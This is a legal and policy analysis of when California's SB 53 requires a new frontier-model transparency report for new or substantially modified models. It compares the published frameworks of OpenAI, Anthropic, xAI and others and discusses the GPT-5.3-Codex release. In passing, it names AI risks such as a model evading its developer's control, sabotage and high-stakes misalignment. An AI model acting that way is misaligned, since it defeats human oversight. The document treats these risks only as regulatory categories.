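# When California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report: new and substantially modified frontier models

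## What the law says triggers a new report

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its state Senate bill number, is a California statute on the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California’s SB 53*, describes it as the first state statute specifically on "frontier" AI, the industry's word for the most advanced models. The Act requires companies that build these models to publish certain documents, report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and let staff who work on risk raise concerns. Companies do not need the state's permission to release a model. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

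SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code). AI companies usually keep changing a model after its first release. They train it further, tighten or loosen its safeguards, give it new tools, and sometimes replace it with another model under the same name. Whether such a change requires a new report depends mostly on the words "substantially modified," which the Act does not define.

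### How developers build and change a model

The model behind a chatbot is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training starts from random weights. A computer gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Engineers repeat this over trillions of words.

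Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The Act's threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that threshold.

The first long training run produces a model that can continue text but makes a poor assistant. The training that follows, called post-training, has two main forms. In fine-tuning, the model continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to legal questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Both change the model's weights. A fine-tuning run can take an afternoon on a few chips, while a large round of reinforcement learning can use a sizable fraction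 of the original run's compute.

Developers can also alter what a model does without changing its weights. They can rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation, let it work longer on a problem before it answers, or adjust the filters that block dangerous requests. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory or sets several copies to work together. A scaffold can turn a model that answers questions about code into one that writes, runs and repairs programs for hours.

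When a laboratory releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. Some cards run to hundreds of pages. Laboratories published them before any law required it, and the Legislature built on that practice in SB 53.

### What a transparency report contains

Subdivision (c) of section 22757.12 sets two levels of disclosure. The lower level applies to every frontier developer, which roughly means anyone who has trained or begun training a model above the threshold. ZwillGen, a law firm, also reads this requirement as covering developers of any size. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output (text, images, sound), intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These items could fit on one page,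 and none of them concerns the model's dangers.

The higher level binds only large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Their reports must also summarize four things:

- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
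- other steps the developer took to meet its own frontier AI framework, the published protocol in which it explains how it manages such risks.

The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

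So wrongly deciding that an update needs no report matters much more when the developer is large. If a smaller developer makes this mistake, the public loses details such as the release date and supported languages, whereas a large developer's mistake also deprives the public of the only account of catastrophic risk that the Act requires a company to publish for a particular release.

Neither kind of developer has to write a separate document. Subdivision (c)(3) lets them publish the required information as part of a larger one, "including a system card or model card." A system card that omits required information, such as the intended uses or the role of outside evaluators, does not comply. Because laboratories also publish system cards voluntarily, a reader cannot tell from a card's existence whether the company thought the law required it. Developers may redact passages to protect trade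 secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with," deployment, with no grace period. A report on a modified model must contain all the same items as a report on a new one, but the developer can meet this requirement by revising its earlier report.

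### Four questions about a release

A release requires a report only if the product is a frontier model, it is new or substantially modified, someone is deploying it, and that person or company is a frontier developer. The statute defines the terms used in three of these four conditions, and those three are easy to judge for most releases by the big laboratories.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Act defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total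 is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model passes the threshold during reinforcement learning. Because it was not a frontier model before then, the result is a new frontier model rather than a modified version of an existing one.

The compute total can only grow, so once a model is above the threshold, every later version that the same developer builds on it is too, however small the update. A separate small model may fall below the threshold even if it learned from a larger one. Developers often train a compact model to imitate a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The statutory count covers the compact model's own training and any earlier model that the developer modified to make it. The statute does not mention the compute behind a larger model whose answers served as examples, so the compact model may need no report, however capable it is.

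Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal summary published after Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026, estimated that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold. It cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also noted that the California law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company has its offices.

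Deploying a frontier model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." The definition covers a chatbot, paid access for programmers, and weights that anyone can download. It sets no minimum number of recipients, so one outside customer is enough. A company that uses a model only internally does not deploy it, though a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The definition does not require a new name or an announcement. If a company quietly replaces the model behind an existing product, third parties receive a version they did not have before, which looks like deployment.

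Under the one exception, a developer does not deploy a model when it gives a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model." The exception clearly covers outside safety testers. Because of the word "primary," it is arguable whether it covers business partners who get early access and report faults but also use the model for their own work.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A business that rents a model to build an application is not a frontier developer. A company that downloads another firm's model and fine-tunes it with little computing power is probably not one either, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used," and the company did not use what went into the original training.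 One could argue that the company inherits that earlier compute, because the definition also refers back to the rule that adds up successive rounds of training.

Read literally, subdivision (c) would also apply to frontier developers that host other companies' new frontier models, because it refers to deploying "a new frontier model" without the word "its." The rest of the section makes that reading doubtful, since a large developer's risk summaries must come from assessments under its own framework, which covers its own models.

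### "New," "version" and the missing baseline

The remaining question is whether the model is new or substantially modified, and SB 53 defines neither term. "New" could mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, that the model has a new name, or that no third party has had it before. Suppose a company trains a model, uses it internally for six months, adjusts it lightly and then sells it. If the internal model counts as an "existing" frontier model, the company might argue that it has released a version of that model without substantial modification and so doesn't have to publish a report. The public would then never get a report on either version. The sensible reading is that a model is new the first time a third party can use it, but a court would have to supply that reading.

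Whether a developer has made a modified "version" of a model depends on what counts as the model. If the model is only its weights, a new scaffold does not modify it, even if the combined system can do much more. The Act partly supports this reading. Its definition of deployment refers to combining a model with "other software," which implies that the model is separate from the software around it. The definition of catastrophic risk makes the same distinction, excluding harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. But the Act also defines an artificial intelligence model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and "system" is broad enough that it could cover more than weights. A developer that sells a model and its tools as one product, under one name, would have some difficulty explaining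 why only the weights count.

Whether a modification counts as substantial can depend on which earlier version it is compared with, and the Act identifies that version only as "an existing frontier model." For example, a developer might score a model's help with cyberattacks on a scale of 100, treat a rise of ten points as substantial, and release four updates in a year that each add three points. Comparing each update with the one before would never trigger a report, but comparing each with the last version that had a report would trigger one at the fourth update, which is twelve points higher. The statutory words fit both methods, but comparing with the last reported version serves the law's purpose better because that is the version the public knows about. The existing model can also be one released before 2026, whose developer did not have to publish a report at the time but must publish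 one for a substantially modified version released now.

The Act also does not specify how to measure a modification. A developer might look at how much compute it used for the change, how far scores on capability tests moved, or whether its risk assessment changed. The required contents of the report give modest support for treating a modification as substantial when it makes an important part of the previous report wrong. For example, the old report no longer describes the product if a new version produces video where the old one produced only text, and a large developer's old risk summary is out of date if a new version gives far more help with a biological weapon. This test is an inference from the structure of the section, and the Act does not state it.

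### A test that large developers write themselves

Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company determines "when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures" under subdivision (c). The company must publish that framework, implement it and comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have described how they make this determination in quite different terms.

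This fits the general design of the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes an approach in which government trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but has the power to check their claims. The drawback here is that each large developer states its own rule for when reporting starts, even though the Legislature's findings called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting." Two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one would publish a new report.

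The main legal question about (a)(6) is how far a company's own test binds anyone else. A developer would argue that the Legislature left the decision to it, because the provision refers to how the developer "determines" the matter and no one else has the job of defining the phrase. On this reading, a company that has published a test and followed it has complied. The odd phrase "substantially modified enough" helps this argument a little, since it could suggest that some substantial modifications are not substantial enough, leaving some room for the company's judgment.

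The better reading is that (a)(6) requires the company to disclose its method without changing the duty in subdivision (c). Subdivision (c) requires a report when the developer deploys a substantially modified model, not when it "determines" that a model is substantially modified. Elsewhere in the same subdivision, the Legislature tied a duty to the company's own document by asking for risk assessments conducted "pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework." It could have done the same for the trigger. The same trigger also applies to smaller frontier developers, which need not have a framework. For them, the words must have a meaning independent of any company document, and it would be strange if the same words in the same subdivision had no such meaning for larger companies. On this view, a published test is evidence of a reasonable approach, but a court could still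 find it too narrow.

Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report for every substantially modified version, but they have no duty to state how they decide which versions qualify. The Act's civil penalty for failing to publish applies only to large developers. If a smaller developer releases an update without a report, outsiders have no published rule for checking whether one was required.

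A large developer can also change its test. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Narrowing the test would very probably count as material. But because the 30 days start after the change, a developer could adopt a narrower test, release an update under it without a report, and publish the new test some weeks later. Whether the developer had complied with its framework would depend on which text was in force on the day of the release, and the Act has no provision on that point.

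The Act does not expressly empower any agency to define "substantially modified" by regulation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the yearly review that the department must conduct, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The review covers the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether the definitions could be simpler, and it took public input until June 2026. The review does not cover the trigger for a new report, though the trigger would benefit from the same attention. The Legislature could also amend the statute. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a panel that Newsom convened recommended state standards for safety, security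 and transparency in November 2026, but that recommendation does not change the statute's wording.

### "Substantial" and "material"

Without a definition, a court would look at how the Legislature used similar words nearby. The Act has two adjectives for important changes.

| Provision | Words | What changes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22757.11(i)(2) | "other material modifications" | A foundation model | The compute counts toward 10^26 |
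| 22757.12(a)(6) | "substantially modified enough" | A frontier model | The framework must explain the developer's test |
| 22757.12(b)(2) | "material modification" | The framework | Publication and justification within 30 days |
| 22757.12(c) | "substantially modified version" | A frontier model | A transparency report at or before release |

Developers have a good argument that "substantially modified" requires more than "materially modified," because courts often presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in one statute. The compute rule lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications," and the word "other" means that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material modifications too. If the two terms meant the same thing, every fine-tuned release would need a new report, even one that only made a chatbot more polite. The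 Legislature could have required that by using the same word in both places.

A weakness in the argument is that the compute rule serves a different purpose from the reporting requirement. Without a broad compute rule, a company could stop its first run just short of 10^26 operations, call everything afterward fine-tuning, and stay outside the Act. The Legislature therefore had reason to count nearly all later training toward the threshold. That does not show that it meant "material" to be a lower bar than "substantial" when it wrote the reporting requirement.

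Alternatively, the two words may measure different things. Lawyers usually call a fact material if it would matter to someone making a decision, such as a reasonable investor, while "substantial" can refer simply to amount. The difference is serious when a small change has a large effect. For example, a fine-tuning run that uses 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the Act's threshold, could remove a model's tendency to refuse questions about biological weapons. The run would add little training but make the model much more dangerous. A court that equated "substantial" with quantity would excuse the developer from reporting this change, even though the law exists to bring such changes to light.

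The Act's other uses of "substantial" and "substantially" do not require that result. In the definition of catastrophic risk, information is "substantially similar" to a public source when the two are alike in what matters. In the whistleblower provisions, a "substantial danger" is a serious one, so neither phrase refers to quantity alone.

It is also possible that the drafters were following habit. The bill's official summary describes an existing California law that requires developers to document their training data when they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" of one. A later statute on companion chatbots requires a risk assessment before an operator offers a "new or substantially modified" chatbot, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. California seems to use "substantial" for changes to AI products,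 while "material" is a common word for changes to a company's policies. The compute rule is an exception, since it applies "material" to a model. Still, the pattern makes it less likely that the drafters chose the two words to set different thresholds.

Section 5(b) of the bill requires courts to read the Act liberally "to effectuate its purposes." The findings state those purposes as more transparency and timely, accurate information for government and the public. The Legislature was concerned about burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, not on the large developers that must provide risk summaries. Even so, a judge may hesitate to penalize a company for misinterpreting a phrase the Legislature left undefined, especially if the company had published a reasonable test and followed it.

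Together, these points favor a middle reading. "Substantially modified" probably means more than routine fine-tuning, because otherwise almost any retrained release would require a report. But a court should measure the change by its effect on the model's risks and on the accuracy of the last report, and give little weight to how much compute the change took. Under this reading, the developer would need to publish a new report for the model that had lost its refusals but not for the polite chatbot.

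## How OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers say they decide

AI companies began publishing protocols for handling dangerous models well before SB 53. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first to September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The protocols mostly explain what a company will do if a model becomes able to help with something like a biological weapon. SB 53 added the narrower question of when a changed model needs a new transparency report.

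OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one document to comply with the law and another that is voluntary. The Act requires large developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks, but it doesn't require them to follow their voluntary policies. A precise commitment about modified models therefore carries less legal weight if the company makes it only in the voluntary document.

### OpenAI's rule for updating reports

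OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. The document is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act.

Under section 4 of the framework, OpenAI records its risk assessments in a "model report," which it says is what SB 53 calls a transparency report. It updates a model report when it reasonably believes that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the model's systemic risks. OpenAI's use of "systemic risks" includes the Act's catastrophic risks. The company gives three examples of what could undermine that basis: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

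These examples cover more than changes to a model's weights. A scaffold that lets an unchanged model carry out attacks by itself could count as an integration that increases risk. But the update rule applies only to models "subject to the EU AI Act." The framework has no equivalent rule for California and does not define a substantially modified model.

The European limit may make little difference for a model that OpenAI releases in both Europe and the United States, because an update for Europe would also update the report Californians read. The limit matters more when the company releases a version in the United States first. Even for a model released everywhere on the same day, the rule differs from SB 53 in two ways.

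One difference is timing. SB 53 requires the report before or at deployment, while OpenAI promises an update "as appropriate" after it completes a risk assessment, with no deadline tied to the release. OpenAI could follow its framework and still publish the update weeks after customers got the modified model. But it evaluates covered models before deployment, so it should usually have the evidence it needs to publish on time.

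OpenAI's threshold for updating a report also differs from SB 53's, under which a modification can be substantial even if the risk remains acceptable. Suppose a new version is much better at finding flaws in software, and OpenAI adds filters that keep the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI could argue that the report needs no update because its reasons for accepting the risk still hold. A critic could reply that they don't, because the old report relied on the model's limited ability and the new case relies on filters. The critic has the better reading, particularly since OpenAI's own examples include a material change in capabilities, but OpenAI's wording leaves room for the company's argument.

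OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

Measuring capabilities against the last update is sensible because it catches gradual change. SB 53 has no counterpart to the exception for planned releases. If OpenAI released a substantially modified version on March 1 and planned a stronger model for March 25, the Act would still require a report on March 1. A safer version can also need a new report if the old report no longer describes it accurately. In context, these exceptions probably apply only to the six-month review, not to the decision at release.

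The passage most relevant to the decision at release covers "light touch" evaluations, which are smaller tests that OpenAI runs separately from a full risk assessment. OpenAI might run them when it releases an updated model, for example, partly to determine whether the model report needs an update. OpenAI does not mention the EU AI Act in this passage, so it could apply in California. However, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run such tests, and it does not specify any result that would make an update necessary.

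OpenAI could have based a clearer test on its existing scale, which sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers help comparable to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model equipped with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI could promise a new transparency report whenever an updated model reaches a higher tier, but only as a minimum, because that rule would miss large changes within a tier.

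The framework also does not identify who decides whether a report needs updating. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States, the company's lawyers oversee changes to the framework, and an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on decisions to accept risk. Any of the three might decide whether a modification is substantial.

### OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework

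SB 53 required large developers to have a published framework from January 1, 2026, almost five months before OpenAI released this one. OpenAI (2026) did not say in its announcement what had served as its framework until then. It was most likely the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks. Controlplane Labs' *they asked for regulation*, a blog post on the dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes that policy as the safety document OpenAI published to comply with SB 53.

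That description is at least partly wrong. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, dates version 2 of the Preparedness Framework to April 15, 2025, more than five months before Newsom signed the Act. OpenAI could still have relied on the existing framework once the law took effect, but a blog post is weak evidence that it did.

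The Preparedness Framework covers new models, changed deployment conditions, and incremental updates with unexpected gains in capability. This list is more directly relevant to when SB 53 requires a new report than section 4 of the newer framework is, because it distinguishes changes to an existing model that need new safety work from those that don't. It also covers changes that don't alter the weights, such as giving a model to a different group of users.

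The list has two drawbacks as a test under SB 53. It determines when OpenAI's internal safety process applies, and the company could complete that process without publishing a transparency report. It also depends on what the company expected. If OpenAI's researchers correctly predicted that an update would double a model's success rate at finding software flaws, the rule about incremental updates would not require an assessment, because the gain was expected. OpenAI would presumably assess the update anyway or treat it as a new model.

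Since May 2026, OpenAI has identified the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It still calls the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, and the Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold. To hold OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework's coverage rules under SB 53, someone would have to show that those rules are part of the Governance Framework. OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe" its practices slightly supports that argument.

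### Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses its Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy separate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic's announcement on December 19, 2025 made it the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the Act. In the announcement, Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

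The announcement lists the Compliance Framework's subjects: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control; tiers for measuring capabilities; the protection of model weights; and the response to safety incidents. The Transparency Hub, a web page on safety practices that Anthropic updated on July 23, 2026, gives a similar list and adds harmful manipulation. Neither summary explains how the company decides that a model is substantially modified. Under SB 53, only the criterion in the Compliance Framework itself counts.

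Those other documents show how Anthropic approaches similar decisions. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic promises a system card or an addendum to one "with each new model family release," which doesn't promise a card for a later model in the same family. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it contrasts periodic risk reports with system cards in a way that implies a card for every new model. Neither statement mentions modified versions of an existing model. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic recommended that companies update their system cards "if models are substantially modified" but, like California before it, didn't define that phrase.

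Anthropic's most precise published trigger is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 8, 2026. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some it uses internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. These risks concern chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions where it could do great damage), and the automation of research and development.

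Anthropic publishes an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model the company has publicly analyzed.

Three months earlier, under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective April 2, Anthropic compared a new public model only with the models in its latest Risk Report. According to the policy's version history, version 3.3, of May 26, refined the company's approach to updates on individual models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic also compares a new public model with models it has analyzed in a system card or another public document.

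The difference in wording can decide whether a release needs a separate analysis. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers a model that scores 60 on a capability test. Anthropic then publishes a system card analyzing the risks of a model that scores 70, and later releases one that scores 74. The relevant gain is 14 points under the April wording and 4 points under the July wording.

The July baseline suits a transparency rule fairly well, since it measures each model against what the public already knows. It also accounts for gradual change, because updates don't enter the baseline until Anthropic has analyzed their risks. A weakness is that a superficial analysis raises the baseline as much as a thorough one.

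The trigger for public models depends on capability, which is a bigger problem for SB 53's purposes. The fine-tuned model in the earlier example, which stops refusing questions about biological weapons, has no more biological knowledge than before. The Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not require a separate analysis at release, even though the risk has risen sharply. OpenAI's test would probably cover this change, at least for models subject to European law, because the refusals were part of the reason for accepting the risk. Anthropic has committed to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it has described, but generally in a later Risk Report, which could be months away.

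Anthropic has also used a particular model as a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. A fixed baseline is easy for outsiders to follow, but as models improve, nearly every release will exceed it, so it will no longer distinguish large changes from small ones.

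Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, decides how to interpret and apply the policy, and approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive. The company shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected noncompliance, so staff have some ability to challenge a decision. Outsiders still have to rely mainly on the company's account. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, found the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but noted that they "largely rely on self-reporting."

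Across these documents, OpenAI and Anthropic use quite different tests for when a model needs new work or new disclosure.

| Developer and document | Stated test | What it measures | Who decides | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: model report updates | Basis for accepting risk "materially undermined," for models subject to the EU AI Act | Risk | No named person or group | May 28, 2026 |
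| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: light touch evaluations | Optional tests at points such as the release of an updated model | Judgment, informed by tests | No named person or group | May 28, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (voluntary) | New models, changed deployment conditions, or incremental updates with unexpected capability gains | Capability and conditions of use | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | April 15, 2025 |
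| Anthropic, Transparency Hub: system cards | "Each new model family release" | Place in the product line | No named person or group | July 23, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary): public models | "Significantly more capable" than all models with a published risk analysis | Capability | Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | July 8, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary): internal models | Risks that significantly exceed those of all models with a published analysis | Risk | Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | July 8, 2026 |

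None of these tests uses training compute.

### xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

xAI, the developer of Grok, adopted a framework dated December 31, 2025, one day before SB 53 took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) contains a statement that it complies with the Act. A later version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026. A statement of compliance does not tell readers how xAI identifies a substantially modified model.

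When the Future of Life Institute compared companies' policies in November 2025, Google DeepMind's was dated September 22, 2025, and Meta's July 14. Both companies issued those versions before Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, so neither yet had to explain how it identified a substantially modified model. A general rule in an older policy could still satisfy the Act if it shows how the company decides when a changed model needs a report.

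Both companies have since updated their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller documents as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. These general criticisms don't establish that any particular company left out the test that California requires. But if a framework has neither a threshold nor a named decision-maker, outsiders will struggle to predict which releases will come with a new report.

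Microsoft easily exceeds the Act's revenue threshold, so whether (a)(6) applies to it depends on whether it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its appearance on METR's list does not by itself show that it has, because some companies with voluntary policies may never have trained a model that large.

### Whether the frameworks satisfy the Act

Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large developer to describe how it decides when a model has been modified enough to need a new transparency report, and how it revisits and updates its framework. The National Law Review's summary says the description of framework updates must include "any criteria that trigger updates." The word "any" suggests that a company could have no fixed criteria for revising its framework. The requirement about modified models has no such qualifier, so the company has to describe some method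 for deciding.

The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A company could presumably describe a process and leave the outcome to expert judgment. At a minimum, a reader should be able to learn what the company examines, which earlier version it compares the model with, and who decides. The Act does not list these items, but a description without any of them would explain almost nothing about "how" the company decides.

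OpenAI reviews its framework at least once every 12 months and publishes material changes, with the reasons for them, within 30 days. That schedule meets the Act's deadline, but it still allows the gap noted earlier between adopting a new test and publishing it. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point because the company promises to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect.

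OpenAI's best defense on modified models combines several passages. Its model report is also its transparency report, its rule for updating that report refers to material changes in capability and risk, and it can run light-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model. SB 53 does not require a separate heading for California. OpenAI also sells largely the same models in California and Europe, so a court might accept one rule for both places.

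This defense probably fails. OpenAI chose to limit its main update rule to models subject to European law, and a reader cannot assume that the rule covers other models. The optional evaluations don't fill the gap, because OpenAI may skip them and does not say how the results would lead to a decision. The framework therefore omits what (a)(6) requires, or at best includes it by implication. OpenAI could fix this with one sentence, such as a promise to publish a new transparency report before it releases any version whose capabilities or risks have materially changed since the last one.

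For Anthropic, the answer depends on the text of the Compliance Framework. If the framework included the trigger from the Responsible Scaling Policy, that would be a reasonable start, because the trigger specifies what Anthropic compares and with which models. The trigger would need to cover riskier behavior and weaker safeguards as well as greater capability. It would also need to cover cyberattacks, which the Act includes in its catastrophic risks but the policy leaves out of the risks that define its baseline.

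### Flexible tests and their critics

All of these tests depend heavily on words such as "materially" and "significantly." The best argument for such words is that nobody has a reliable number to replace them, and Anthropic's early experience supports this. Its first policy called for a safety margin expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. After a year, the company reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days after a fixed three-month deadline because its staff used the extra time to get better results from the models. The company later lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

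Tests of a model's capabilities remain uncertain. OpenAI treats a single measurement as a lower bound, because better scaffolds and techniques may later reveal more capability. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that promised a new report after, say, a ten-point rise on a particular test would be relying on a score that may be a poor measure of danger. It could also avoid the report by tuning an update to score only nine points higher.

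A fixed rule could also produce too many reports. If a company had to repeat its risk assessment for every minor update, its specialists would spend time on changes that matter little, and readers would have trouble finding the reports that matter. Anthropic's policy lets it analyze similar models together for roughly this reason. Flexible wording also covers changes that a numerical rule might omit, including OpenAI's example of a new integration.

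A flexible test, however, is very hard for anyone outside the company to check. To judge whether a model's capabilities have materially changed, an outsider needs results from tests of dangerous capabilities, which the company often publishes only in the report it is deciding whether to publish. Independent researchers can run some tests, but they usually cannot see the company's internal evaluations or test the model without its safeguards. The company also has an incentive to decide that no report is needed, since a report takes work, can delay a release, and may reveal unwelcome findings.

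Vague wording also undermines the standardized reporting the Legislature wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic could each apply their own test honestly and still reach different conclusions about the same fine-tuned model, because one test emphasizes risk and the other emphasizes capability.

The objections to a single number are convincing, but they don't justify leaving out everything else. A company can still rely on expert judgment while naming the last reported version as the baseline, listing changes that will always require a report, such as reaching a higher risk tier or removing a major safeguard, and identifying the person who decides the remaining cases. It could also publish a short note with each update it considers insubstantial, citing the earlier report that still applies and giving its reasons. SB 53 does not require such a note, but the note would take little effort to write and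 would give outsiders something specific to check.

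## GPT-5.3-Codex: further training and fine-tuned variants

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It is a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs and uses other software to finish long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI already offered two closely related models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so the release could count as either a new model or a modified version of an existing one. OpenAI published a system card the same day, which met the Act's deadline in either case.

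### A new model or a modified one

OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-5.3-Codex support calling it either a new model or a further version of existing ones. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the model combines the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, which makes it sound like a further version. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), calls it "a new model" and mentions "the training run for this release." It also says the model differed so much from its predecessors that early testing produced many counterintuitive results.

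OpenAI did not disclose whether it built GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5.2's weights or how much compute it used. The chipmaker NVIDIA wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on two generations of NVIDIA hardware but GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on the newer one. If "trained" includes pretraining, GPT-5.3-Codex can't be a continuation of GPT-5.2. But this is weak evidence, because NVIDIA was promoting its chips and may have meant only the post-training.

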